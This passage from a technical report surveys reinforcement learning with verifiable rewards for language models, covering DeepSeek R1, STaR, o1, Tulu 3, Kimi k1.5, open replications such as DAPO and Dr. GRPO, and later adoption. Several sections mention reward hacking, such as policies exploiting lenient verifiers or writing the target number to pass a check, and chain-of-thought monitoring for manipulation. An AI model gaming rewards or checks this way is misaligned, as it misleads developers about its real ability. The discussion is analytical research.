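The need for retraining follows from the first reason. If a reward model stayed accurate as the policy changed, DeepSeek could train it only once. It would then need compute only for that initial training and for scoring each rollout, both of which DeepSeek accepted for R1's general tasks.

The second reason still adds to the argument, because the first shows only that a fixed reward model is risky. The obvious response is to keep updating the reward model, and retraining it had improved DeepSeek's own mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek's objection was that updating takes too many resources and complicates the pipeline.

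Complexity is the stronger part of that answer. In the PURE experiments, one run collapsed only a few updates after the first warning signs, so retraining every 400 steps could easily come too late. Continuous updates like PRIME's would come sooner, but two large networks would be changing at once, and when performance dropped, engineers would have to work out which one caused it. With a fixed checker, they have one fewer changing part to investigate.

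On reasoning tasks, PRIME's reward model is easy to update because a checker supplies the labels, but a developer with such a checker could also train with it alone. Adding PRIME makes sense only if its token scores speed up learning enough to justify running a second network. DeepSeek judged that its own process reward model did not justify the extra computation, while Cui and colleagues found that theirs did on a much smaller policy.

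No checker can label responses to writing and other general requests, so every round of retraining needs new judgements from people or another model. DeepSeek describes limiting the use of its helpfulness model to 400 steps during R1's final stage, but does not describe retraining it in that stage.

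## Verifiable rewards before R1: early work, OpenAI o1, Tulu 3 and Kimi k1.5

When DeepSeek released R1, other researchers had been training language models on answers checked for correctness for almost three years. Lambert calls the core idea, updating a model according to whether its answer is correct, almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. He says the earlier methods either never reached R1's scale or improved mathematics and coding while weakening other abilities.

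### Early work on checked answers

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used checked answers to select training data, without a full reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers showed a model a few worked examples and had it write step-by-step solutions to many problems. When it got a problem wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached the right answer, including those written with this help, and repeated the process.

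This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest such algorithms multiply each rollout's parameter update by its reward, so right answers become more likely and wrong ones have no effect.

STaR had two weaknesses that also affect later methods. First, the starting model had to do better than chance. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. Second, bad reasoning can lead to the right answer when a question is easy to guess. If a model asked whether 51 is prime answered "no, because it is greater than 50", STaR would train on that explanation because the answer is right.

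*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, examined when checking the final answer is enough. They found that feedback on final answers improved accuracy efficiently, since it needs few labels, but that getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. R1-Zero's mathematics problems fit the first case if the user only wants the answer, but not if the user is a student who also needs correct steps to learn from.

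Meanwhile, researchers working on code generation were basing rewards on whether programs compiled and ran correctly. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), CompCoder (2022) rewarded programs that compiled, and CodeRL (2022) rewarded programs that passed unit tests. CodeRL also trained a second network to predict whether a program would work, which gave the policy feedback on every token. *RLTF* (2023) added the compiler's error messages and their locations, so the feedback could identify the faulty part of a program. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) says that these methods still had sparse rewards and unstable training.

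*ReFT* (2024) came closer to the later recipe. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to write out its reasoning. PPO then trained it on the same questions, letting it try several routes to the correct answer. ReFT beat supervised fine-tuning on three mathematics datasets with two base models, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it needed no additional data. But it did need worked solutions. *OpenRFT* (2024) reports that ReFT could not be applied directly to training data without reasoning steps, the kind of data DeepSeek deliberately chose for R1-Zero.

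### What OpenAI published about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It says that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to think productively using its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

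One chart shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning, and another shows the same pattern for the computation used to answer each question. Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies it by the same factor.

On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with "a learned scoring function" raised it to 93%, so OpenAI had a neural network that was useful for judging solutions.

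OpenAI used a learned scoring function again when a version of o1 with extra programming training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote many programs for each problem, then used test cases and the scoring function to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for a random selection. In both cases the function only ranked finished answers, and OpenAI did not say whether it had also used one during training.

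In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how it computed the reward, which problems it trained on, or which reinforcement learning algorithm it used. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders could not examine the reasoning for signs of how OpenAI had trained the model.

OpenAI gave one clue about the reward when it wrote that it could not train user preferences or compliance with its policies into the hidden chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This counts against an RLHF-style reward for the reasoning, but OpenAI could still have used a process reward model that scored only whether the steps were correct.

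### Guesses about o1's reward

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that outside observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people, a more complicated method than checking final answers. CSET linked this view to a 2023 OpenAI paper on process-focused training.

OpenAI's earlier work made the guess reasonable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) argued for feedback on individual steps and released the PRM800K dataset of step labels. Its first author, Hunter Lightman, also worked on o1 and appears in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

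Another common guess was that o1 used tree search. Sequoia Capital introduced the interview by describing o1 as the most general combination yet of language models and the reinforcement learning style of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which Lambert wrote while o1 was still a preview, also compared o1 to AlphaGo as a breakthrough. AlphaGo searched through possible moves and used a neural network to judge the resulting positions. The equivalent in mathematics would be to score partial solutions with a second network and extend the most promising one. A process reward model could provide those scores, so the two guesses were compatible.

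By contrast, *o1: A Technical Primer* argued that reinforcement learning had made o1 better at searching within its own chain of thought, and that o1 had no explicit search algorithm. On this view, the model writes an attempt, detects that it fails and writes another, all in one continuous text.

The assumption that reinforcement learning needs a learned reward model was still around in the month R1 was released. By then, OpenAI had announced a service that let customers fine-tune its reasoning models, using a "grader" to score the outputs. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reasoned that the grader was probably similar to a reward model, since reinforcement learning typically requires one.

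R1 showed that a model could reach scores similar to o1's with checked answers and no search. This made the more complicated guesses about how OpenAI had trained o1 unnecessary but didn't rule them out. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had disclosed little beyond its use of reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought. After R1's release, Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He did not say whether the reward was one of them. Lambert counts o1 and R1 as the first successful uses of verifiable rewards, which is plausible but goes further than OpenAI's announcement.

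### Tulu 3 and the name RLVR

Two months after o1, a group led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which described a training method with a fully public reward. The group started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released their data, code and trained models. They first used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They called the final stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

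They originally planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. Lambert explains that this name was too narrow because some tasks have no single true answer to compare against. For example, many programs can sort a list correctly, and a set of tests can verify all of them.

The reward for a response was:

reward = v − β × KL

Here v is 10 if the response passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. Lambert and colleagues chose 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They standardised the advantages, so the size of the reward mattered mainly relative to the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, a response with a KL divergence of 20 loses 1 point, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Raising the reward to 20 would therefore have had much the same effect as halving β. A response that reached the length limit without finishing was penalised 10 points.

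The training set had about 30,000 prompts from three kinds of task:

| Task | Source of the prompts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | GSM8K training set | The final number matches the answer |
| Competition mathematics | MATH training set | The extracted answer matches the reference |
| Instructions with constraints | Existing instructions, with constraints added | A function for each type of constraint |

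The constraints followed those in IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program can check this by counting paragraphs, but the check is weaker than the mathematics checks because a response can pass without answering the question.

For Tulu 3, Lambert and colleagues used PPO, which needs a value model. They got the best results when they initialised it from a general reward model trained on preferences. They therefore still had to train a reward model, although its scores did not enter the reward. Training the reward model for the 8-billion-parameter policy took 9 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 65 hours for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek avoided this step because GRPO has no value model.

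### What verifiable rewards added to Tulu 3

The table compares each model's score after DPO with its score after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues added the 405-billion-parameter model later and used only MATH problems for its RLVR stage.

| Test | 8 billion parameters (%) | 70 billion (%) | 405 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
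| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of these gains are small, and they may look slightly larger than they are because the researchers selected the final 8-billion-parameter model partly for its MATH and IFEval scores. The exception is the 405-billion-parameter model's 7.4-point rise on MATH, but nearly half of that rise made up for an earlier drop from 63.4% to 59.9% during DPO.

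The researchers also kept some tests aside during development. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one of these, DeepMind Mathematics, from 33.0% to 35.4%, so its improvement in mathematics was not limited to the tests used during development. Instruction following carried over less well. The model's score on a new test with 52 different constraints rose only from 23.9% to 24.3%, far below its 82.4% on IFEval. Other developers' models showed a similar gap, and Lambert and colleagues suspect that models that do well on IFEval have learned its constraints instead of the general skill.

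Tulu 3 did not develop long reasoning like R1-Zero's, and its training gave it little chance to. The 405-billion-parameter run limited responses to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero started with a limit of 32,768. The run also stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing resources, although the MATH score was still rising. At 1,856 responses per step, it generated about 139,000 responses, less than 3% of R1-Zero's total. Its value model had only 8 billion parameters, and the run used PPO with λ at 0.95, the setting that did much worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison. The modest results are therefore poor evidence of what verifiable rewards can achieve in a longer run.

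Lambert and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on DeepSeek's choice. They trained some models on GSM8K with only the checker's reward and others with a reward model's score added to it. The checker alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the score made the results noisier, especially the average across all tests. The reward model had learned general preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset, so the experiment shows that such preferences are a poor supplement to a mathematics checker. It did not test a reward model trained to recognise correct mathematics. Gao, Xu and colleagues had tested one, and adding it to a checker made almost no difference.

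Tulu 3 also showed that over-optimisation can still happen without a learned reward. When the researchers lowered β, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. In the GSM8K experiments, the policy could have got better at word problems and worse at everything else without exploiting flaws in the checker, because the reward did nothing to preserve its other skills. Lambert and colleagues also report over-optimisation on the prompts with constraints, where the check does not measure most of what makes a response good.

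The Tulu 3 paper calls RLVR a novel method but cites predecessors such as VinePPO, which had already trained on GSM8K and MATH with rewards of 1 and 0 earlier in 2024. Tulu 3 added several kinds of check to the training of a general-purpose model and gave them a single name.

### Kimi k1.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a reasoning model in the same week as R1. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5% on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8%, and describes a similar method. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the method used no process reward model, value model or tree search.

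The Kimi team had considered tree search and decided that a model could learn to do it in writing. A search algorithm produces a history of partial solutions and judgements about them. That history can be written as one long text, so a model that writes long enough answers could learn to produce it without a separate algorithm. The primer had suggested essentially the same thing about o1.

The Kimi team argued against a value model because it would discourage mistakes, and a policy can learn to recover from mistakes only if it sometimes makes them. Suppose a policy counts 1 as a prime, reaches 78, notices the error and corrects the answer to 77. An accurate value model would penalise the step where the policy counted 1, because that step made success less likely. A reward for the final answer reinforces the whole sequence, including the recovery. Kambhampati criticised this property of R1's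 training.

Kimi k1.5's policy update also resembles GRPO. The Kimi team sampled several answers per question and subtracted the average reward from each answer's reward, but did not divide by the standard deviation.

#### A language model as the mathematics checker

Kimi k1.5's training differed most from R1-Zero's in how it checked mathematical answers. DeepSeek's filter for fine-tuning data used an algebra library to recognise equivalent expressions, while the Kimi team trained a language model to decide whether an answer matched the reference. They call this model a reward model, but it is a model-based verifier as this report uses the term, because it is given the reference answer.

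They built two versions, each with about 800,000 training examples. One took the question, the reference answer and the response, and directly output a score. The other first reasoned in writing about whether the two answers matched, then gave its judgement.

| Verifier | Accuracy in manual spot checks (%) |
|---|---|
| Score only | 84.4 |
| Reasoning before the judgement | 98.5 |

Writing out the reasoning cut the error rate from about 16% to under 2%, and the Kimi team used this version in training. The paper doesn't report the number of spot checks or how many of the errors were false positives. The false positives matter because a policy can exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, whereas rejecting right ones mainly slows its learning. Accuracy on a sample of ordinary answers can also be misleading, as it was for the weak judge in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

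Still, the Kimi team trained a model to roughly R1's level with a neural network computing part of its reward, so a reward need not come entirely from a fixed program to work at this level. The result also supports DeepSeek's narrower claim that a language model with a reference answer can be a robust judge.

#### Removing questions that are easy to guess

The team also did more than DeepSeek to filter out questions that a model could answer by guessing. They excluded multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs. For the remaining general questions, they asked a model to guess the answer without any reasoning and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. If the guesses were random, this rule would remove about 90% of questions with four options but fewer than 1% of questions whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. DeepSeek kept multiple-choice science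 questions in its training data.

For programming problems, the Kimi team generated test cases automatically, as DeepSeek did for its fine-tuning data. They kept a test case if at least seven of ten submissions known to be correct gave the same output, and kept a problem if at least nine of the ten passed all its remaining tests. Only 323 of a sample of 1,000 contest problems were left after the whole process. Unlike DeepSeek, they don't describe using incorrect submissions to check whether the tests could catch errors.

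#### A reward for shorter answers

Kimi k1.5's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, and the team added a rule to limit this. Among the answers to one question, the shortest earns a bonus of 0.5 if correct, and the longest loses 0.5 whether correct or not. For correct answers in between, the value falls linearly with length. A short wrong answer gets no bonus, so the policy can't gain by cutting answers short. The team multiplied this amount by a weight and added it to the main reward. They first trained without the length rule because it could slow early learning.

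### What R1 shared with earlier work

| Model or method | Reward | Training before reinforcement learning | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReFT* | Final answer | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | PPO |
| o1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tulu 3 | Answer match or constraint check | Fine-tuning and DPO | PPO |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Tests, rules or a model-based verifier | Fine-tuning, including long reasoning examples | Group average as baseline |
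| R1-Zero | Answer match or tests, plus format | None | GRPO |

Others had rewarded checked answers before DeepSeek, including in reinforcement learning for mathematics or code. The Kimi team also decided to do without process reward models, value models and search at about the same time as DeepSeek. DeepSeek took its own path to the method through GRPO and, by its account, the Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero experiment before o1's release.

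R1-Zero's distinctive contribution was omitting worked examples. STaR put a few in its prompts, and ReFT needed a full set. Kimi k1.5 began reinforcement learning only after fine-tuning on a small collection of long solutions that demonstrated planning, checking and changing course, so it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour came from the reward and how much from imitation. R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning stage, although its base model was pre-trained on plenty of human reasoning.

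DeepSeek also released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, so others could run and study the models. Tulu 3 had been more open, since its data and code were public too, but it was not a reasoning model like o1. Moonshot AI did not release Kimi k1.5's weights.

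## Open replications and the adoption of verifiable rewards

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method but did not release the training problems or code, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed the first attempts to reproduce the results and noted that DeepSeek had also left out many of the training settings. DeepSeek published more of these settings with the *Nature* paper in September 2025, months after the main replications.

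Researchers who wanted to repeat the work had to collect thousands of problems with reliable answers, find or write a checker, build a training system and work out the settings by trial and error. They also needed a smaller base model, since few groups could train one with 671 billion parameters. Most chose Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

The replicators had a target score from DeepSeek's own paper, which reported that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with R1-Zero's method. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's worked solutions, a method called distillation, produced a score of 72.6%. DeepSeek therefore recommended distillation for small models, but the replicators mostly wanted to know whether the reinforcement learning worked.

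### The main replications

**TinyZero** appeared in January 2025, days after R1. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on the Countdown number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, one correct answer is 25 + 4 × 6. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward with three parts, for the layout, for using each number exactly once, and for reaching the target. Without the second part, the policy could reach the target by writing "49", which is already in the question.

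Jiayi Pan, who led the Countdown experiment, claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero in that game. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented the work as a copy of R1. The experiment showed that the method could work cheaply on a small model for one kind of puzzle.

**Open-R1** was Hugging Face's attempt to rebuild R1's pipeline in public. Its best-known early result used distillation. The team took 220,000 mathematics problems, had R1 write two to four solutions to each, and used a checker to ensure that every problem had at least one correct solution. A language model judged 12% of the samples. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data gave 36.7% on AIME 2024. The checker selected training examples, as in STaR, rather than supplying a reward. Hugging Face also maintains Math-Verify, an open-source program for comparing mathematical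 answers that several of the reinforcement learning projects used as their checker.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the method depended on the base model by training ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families with GRPO. Each run used only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every model improved. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.5% to 27.2%, well short of DeepSeek's 47.0%.

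Zeng and colleagues deliberately left out the format reward, although their earlier project, SimpleRL-Zero, had used one. Many base models follow instructions poorly, so a strict format rule can penalize a rollout that solves the problem but puts the answer in the wrong place. The group found that enforcing such a rule discouraged exploration, lowered the accuracy the models could reach and often led to overlong reasoning.

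Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to DeepSeek's result in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with PPO on about 129,000 problems, and the model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024. They set PPO's λ to 1.0 because 0.95 made training slower and less stable, which agrees with DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO. They released the code, data and weights.

Their reward was also 1 or 0, with no format reward. The checker read only the text between the answer tags, so a rollout without an answer there scored 0. The accuracy reward therefore also taught the format, which the base model learned quickly. R1-Zero's separate format reward was probably unnecessary if its checker worked the same way.

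Hu and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek used. But each step used 8,192 rollouts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero, so its 1,200 steps come to about 9.8 million rollouts. The full R1-Zero run used 5.3 million. Unless DeepSeek used much larger batches for its Qwen model, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed fewer steps but not less sampling.

**DeepScaleR**, from February 2025, further trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 40,000 competition problems, using accuracy and format rewards. The maximum rollout length was raised from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, above that of o1-preview, the early version of o1. The result shows that rewards based on checked answers can improve a distilled model, but it is weaker evidence about training from a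 base model, because this model had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning.

*DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports the highest score of the six. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with a modified version of GRPO and reached 50% on AIME 2024 in March 2025, with half as many updates as DeepSeek. Comparing the number of updates is fairer here than for Open-Reasoner-Zero because each update used 512 rollouts, the same number as for R1-Zero. The researchers also released their code and data.

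DAPO rewrote its math questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can compare reliably. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, so (3 + √5)/2 became 10. The drawback is that some wrong answers are marked correct, since (2 + √6)/2 also becomes 10.

### The reward rules, and the reasons for them

| Project | Starting model | Algorithm | Accuracy reward | Other rewards | AIME 2024 (%) |
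|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | Expression reaches the target | Format, valid use of the numbers | – |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | None, checker filters the data | – | 36.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B (largest of ten) | GRPO | 1 or 0 | None, format reward dropped | 27.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | PPO | 1 or 0 | None, format reward dropped | 48.1 |
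| DeepScaleR | R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | GRPO | Right or wrong | Format | 43.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO | 1 or −1 | Penalty for very long rollouts | 50 |

The scores are from the first half of 2025, and small differences between them mean little because AIME has only 30 problems and results vary between attempts. Zeng and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% on a single attempt but averaged 24.0% over 32 attempts.

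*DAPO* gives the same first reason as DeepSeek for avoiding a learned reward model: using one "usually suffers from the reward hacking problem". It cites earlier papers for this claim but reports no experiment testing it. Zhang and colleagues also say that reward hacking led recent researchers to favour rule-based rewards.

Preliminary experiments by Hu and colleagues suggested that complicated reward functions were unnecessary and that the policy could exploit them. This is an argument against adding more rules as well as against using learned reward models. Their claim that a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking is too strong, since even a simple checker can accept a wrong answer.

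None of these projects trained the same base model once with a checker and once with a learned reward model. They provide good evidence that a checker is enough to produce large gains, but they don't test DeepSeek's claim that a learned reward model would have failed. Some of the agreement among the projects also comes from copying, since the groups were trying to reproduce R1 and started from its choice of reward.

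### How DAPO changed GRPO

When the DAPO team first ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, it reached only 30% on AIME 2024. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and they added changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise very long rollouts gradually | 41 |
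| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Each version keeps the changes above it, so the gains might have been different in another order. The accuracy rule stayed the same throughout, so a checker alone did not guarantee a good result.

**Rollouts that hit the length limit** made the reward noisy. If a rollout is cut off before it states an answer, the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The team first excluded such rollouts from the update. To discourage long rollouts before they reach the limit, they then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct rollout of 18,432 tokens, for example, scores 0.5 instead of 1.

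**The clipping limit** held back unlikely tokens. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining from an update once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.90 has a limit of 1.08, which it can't reach because no probability exceeds 1. Training can therefore keep reinforcing likely tokens while rare ones gain little. The rollouts for a question become nearly identical, a problem known as entropy collapse. The DAPO team raised the upper ε to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. DeepSeek had used a much looser ε of 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning.

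**Uniform groups** give GRPO no learning signal, and they become more common during training as the policy learns to answer more questions correctly every time. The DAPO team kept sampling new questions until they could fill each batch with groups that had both right and wrong answers. This change brought the largest gain in the table. It required more sampling per batch, but the team found that training still reached the same accuracy sooner.

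**Token weights** depended on rollout length in the version of GRPO they started with, which averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts. A token in a 10,000-token rollout counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. The team found that the model learned too little from good long solutions and that training did too little to discourage long stretches of gibberish and repetition, so they averaged over all the tokens in the group instead. This added only one point to the score, but they say it made training more stable.

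### Dr. GRPO and the dispute over normalisation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, independently criticised the same length weighting. Suppose two wrong rollouts, of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, both have an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token −0.00058 in the shorter rollout and −0.000058 in the longer one, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. Among right answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

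R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that a bias in the GRPO training algorithm may explain part of the growth. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, its responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek has not published its training code, so it is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero.

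Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. The table shows the average size of the advantages in a group of eight, ignoring their signs:

| Right answers out of 8 | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

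GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. With the division, a question that the policy gets right once in eight attempts has 66% as much influence as one it gets right half the time. Without the division, the figure is 44%. Evenly split questions have the most influence either way, and the division only changes how quickly influence falls as the split becomes less even. Bay and Yearick (2026) make a similar point in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

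Researchers still disagree about whether GRPO should include this division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of problems. The results were consistent with the division helping when many problems were still unsolved, but it made no clear difference when the model could already solve most of them. Giving hard questions more weight may be useful when there are many of them to learn from.

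Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 or 0. After 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems). Removing the length term has been less controversial, and Wang and colleagues list seven other methods that also omit it.

### Dropping the KL penalty

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty isn't needed with a checker because, unlike a learned reward model, a checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point.

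Training without the KL penalty needs no reference model. RLHF with PPO uses four large networks, and R1-Zero used two by combining GRPO with rule-based checkers. Removing the penalty leaves only the policy, so rule-based rewards allowed a simpler setup than DeepSeek's own.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, training without the penalty gave the best accuracy and the longest answers. But Zhang and colleagues point to two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and also improved substantially. The Tulu 3 experiments suggested that the penalty can also protect skills the reward does not measure. This matters more for a general assistant than for a model that only has to solve mathematics problems.

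### Adoption in developers' own models

Lambert writes that the whole AI industry prioritised this kind of training soon after o1 and R1. The technical reports of four later models show how developers adapted it.

| Model | Where a program can check the answer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, May 2025) | Rules | Model judge with a reference answer, or a preference reward model |
| Magistral (Mistral AI, June 2025) | Answer match or tests, plus format, length and language rules | Not trained |
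| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI, November 2025) | Answer match, tests or constraint checks | Model judge, with or without a reference answer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Rules, plus a length penalty and a language reward | Model judge with a rubric for each prompt |

Magistral is the closest to R1-Zero, because Mistral trained its larger version by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code without first fine-tuning it on another model's reasoning. A response in the wrong format scores 0, and the checker does not grade it further. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. This avoids the tie in R1-Zero's reward, which gave a wrong answer in the right format the same score as a correct answer in the wrong format. Mistral also adopted DAPO's length penalty and higher clipping limit, and dropped the KL penalty.

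Qwen3 follows R1's longer pipeline. Alibaba first used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, which raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. A later stage covered more than 20 kinds of task and combined rule-based rewards with two kinds of model-based reward.

Olmo 3 extends the approach of Tulu 3, from the same institute. It keeps the checkers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and adds a language model that scores ordinary conversation. The institute also published the data and the model's intermediate versions, so other researchers can examine the effect of each training stage. Lambert reports that Olmo 3's successor, Olmo 3.1 Think, finished training with a run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs.

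DeepSeek kept rule-based rewards for reasoning in its later model V3.2 and extended them to agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score, and gave it a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek also adjusted the KL penalty by subject and reported that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

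By the end of 2025, developers commonly used a checker for answers that a program could verify, and a model judge, often with a reference answer or rubric, for other answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Lambert notes that developers can also add a learned score to a checker's reward, but that most do not for mathematics and code.

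The boundary between rule-based and verifiable rewards is not always clear. ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 uses language models to verify answers because fixed rules fail in unusual cases. SWE-RL, a method for fixing software bugs, uses a rule-based reward that doesn't verify that the program works. It scores a model's corrected code by its similarity to the fix that programmers accepted. This avoids running slow tests, but a valid repair written differently can get a low score.

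### What developers do not disclose

These conclusions come from companies that publish technical reports, and even those reports are incomplete. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. The developers released weights in 24 cases, but all or most of the data in only 10. Without the problems, reference answers and tests, outsiders can't measure how often a checker was wrong.

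OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores and safety evaluations for their leading models, but generally not the training problems, reward functions or algorithm details. OpenAI's announcement of o1 omitted all three. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reward in these companies' training comes from checkers and how much from learned judges. The companies may well divide the reward between the two as open laboratories do, but the public evidence does not establish this.

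### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the return to a learned judge

In November 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which describes a model trained to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, a task left out of R1-Zero's training. The model's reward came mainly from a learned verifier, a language model that reads and grades proofs.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for the change. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, since a model can reach it through faulty logic or lucky errors. Many theorem-proving problems also have no final answer to compare, because they ask for the derivation itself. Both reasons concern the limits of checking final answers, and neither depends on learned judges having become safe from exploitation.

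The verifier's training still relied on a rule. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall but with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict those grades, with this reward for each prediction in the required format:

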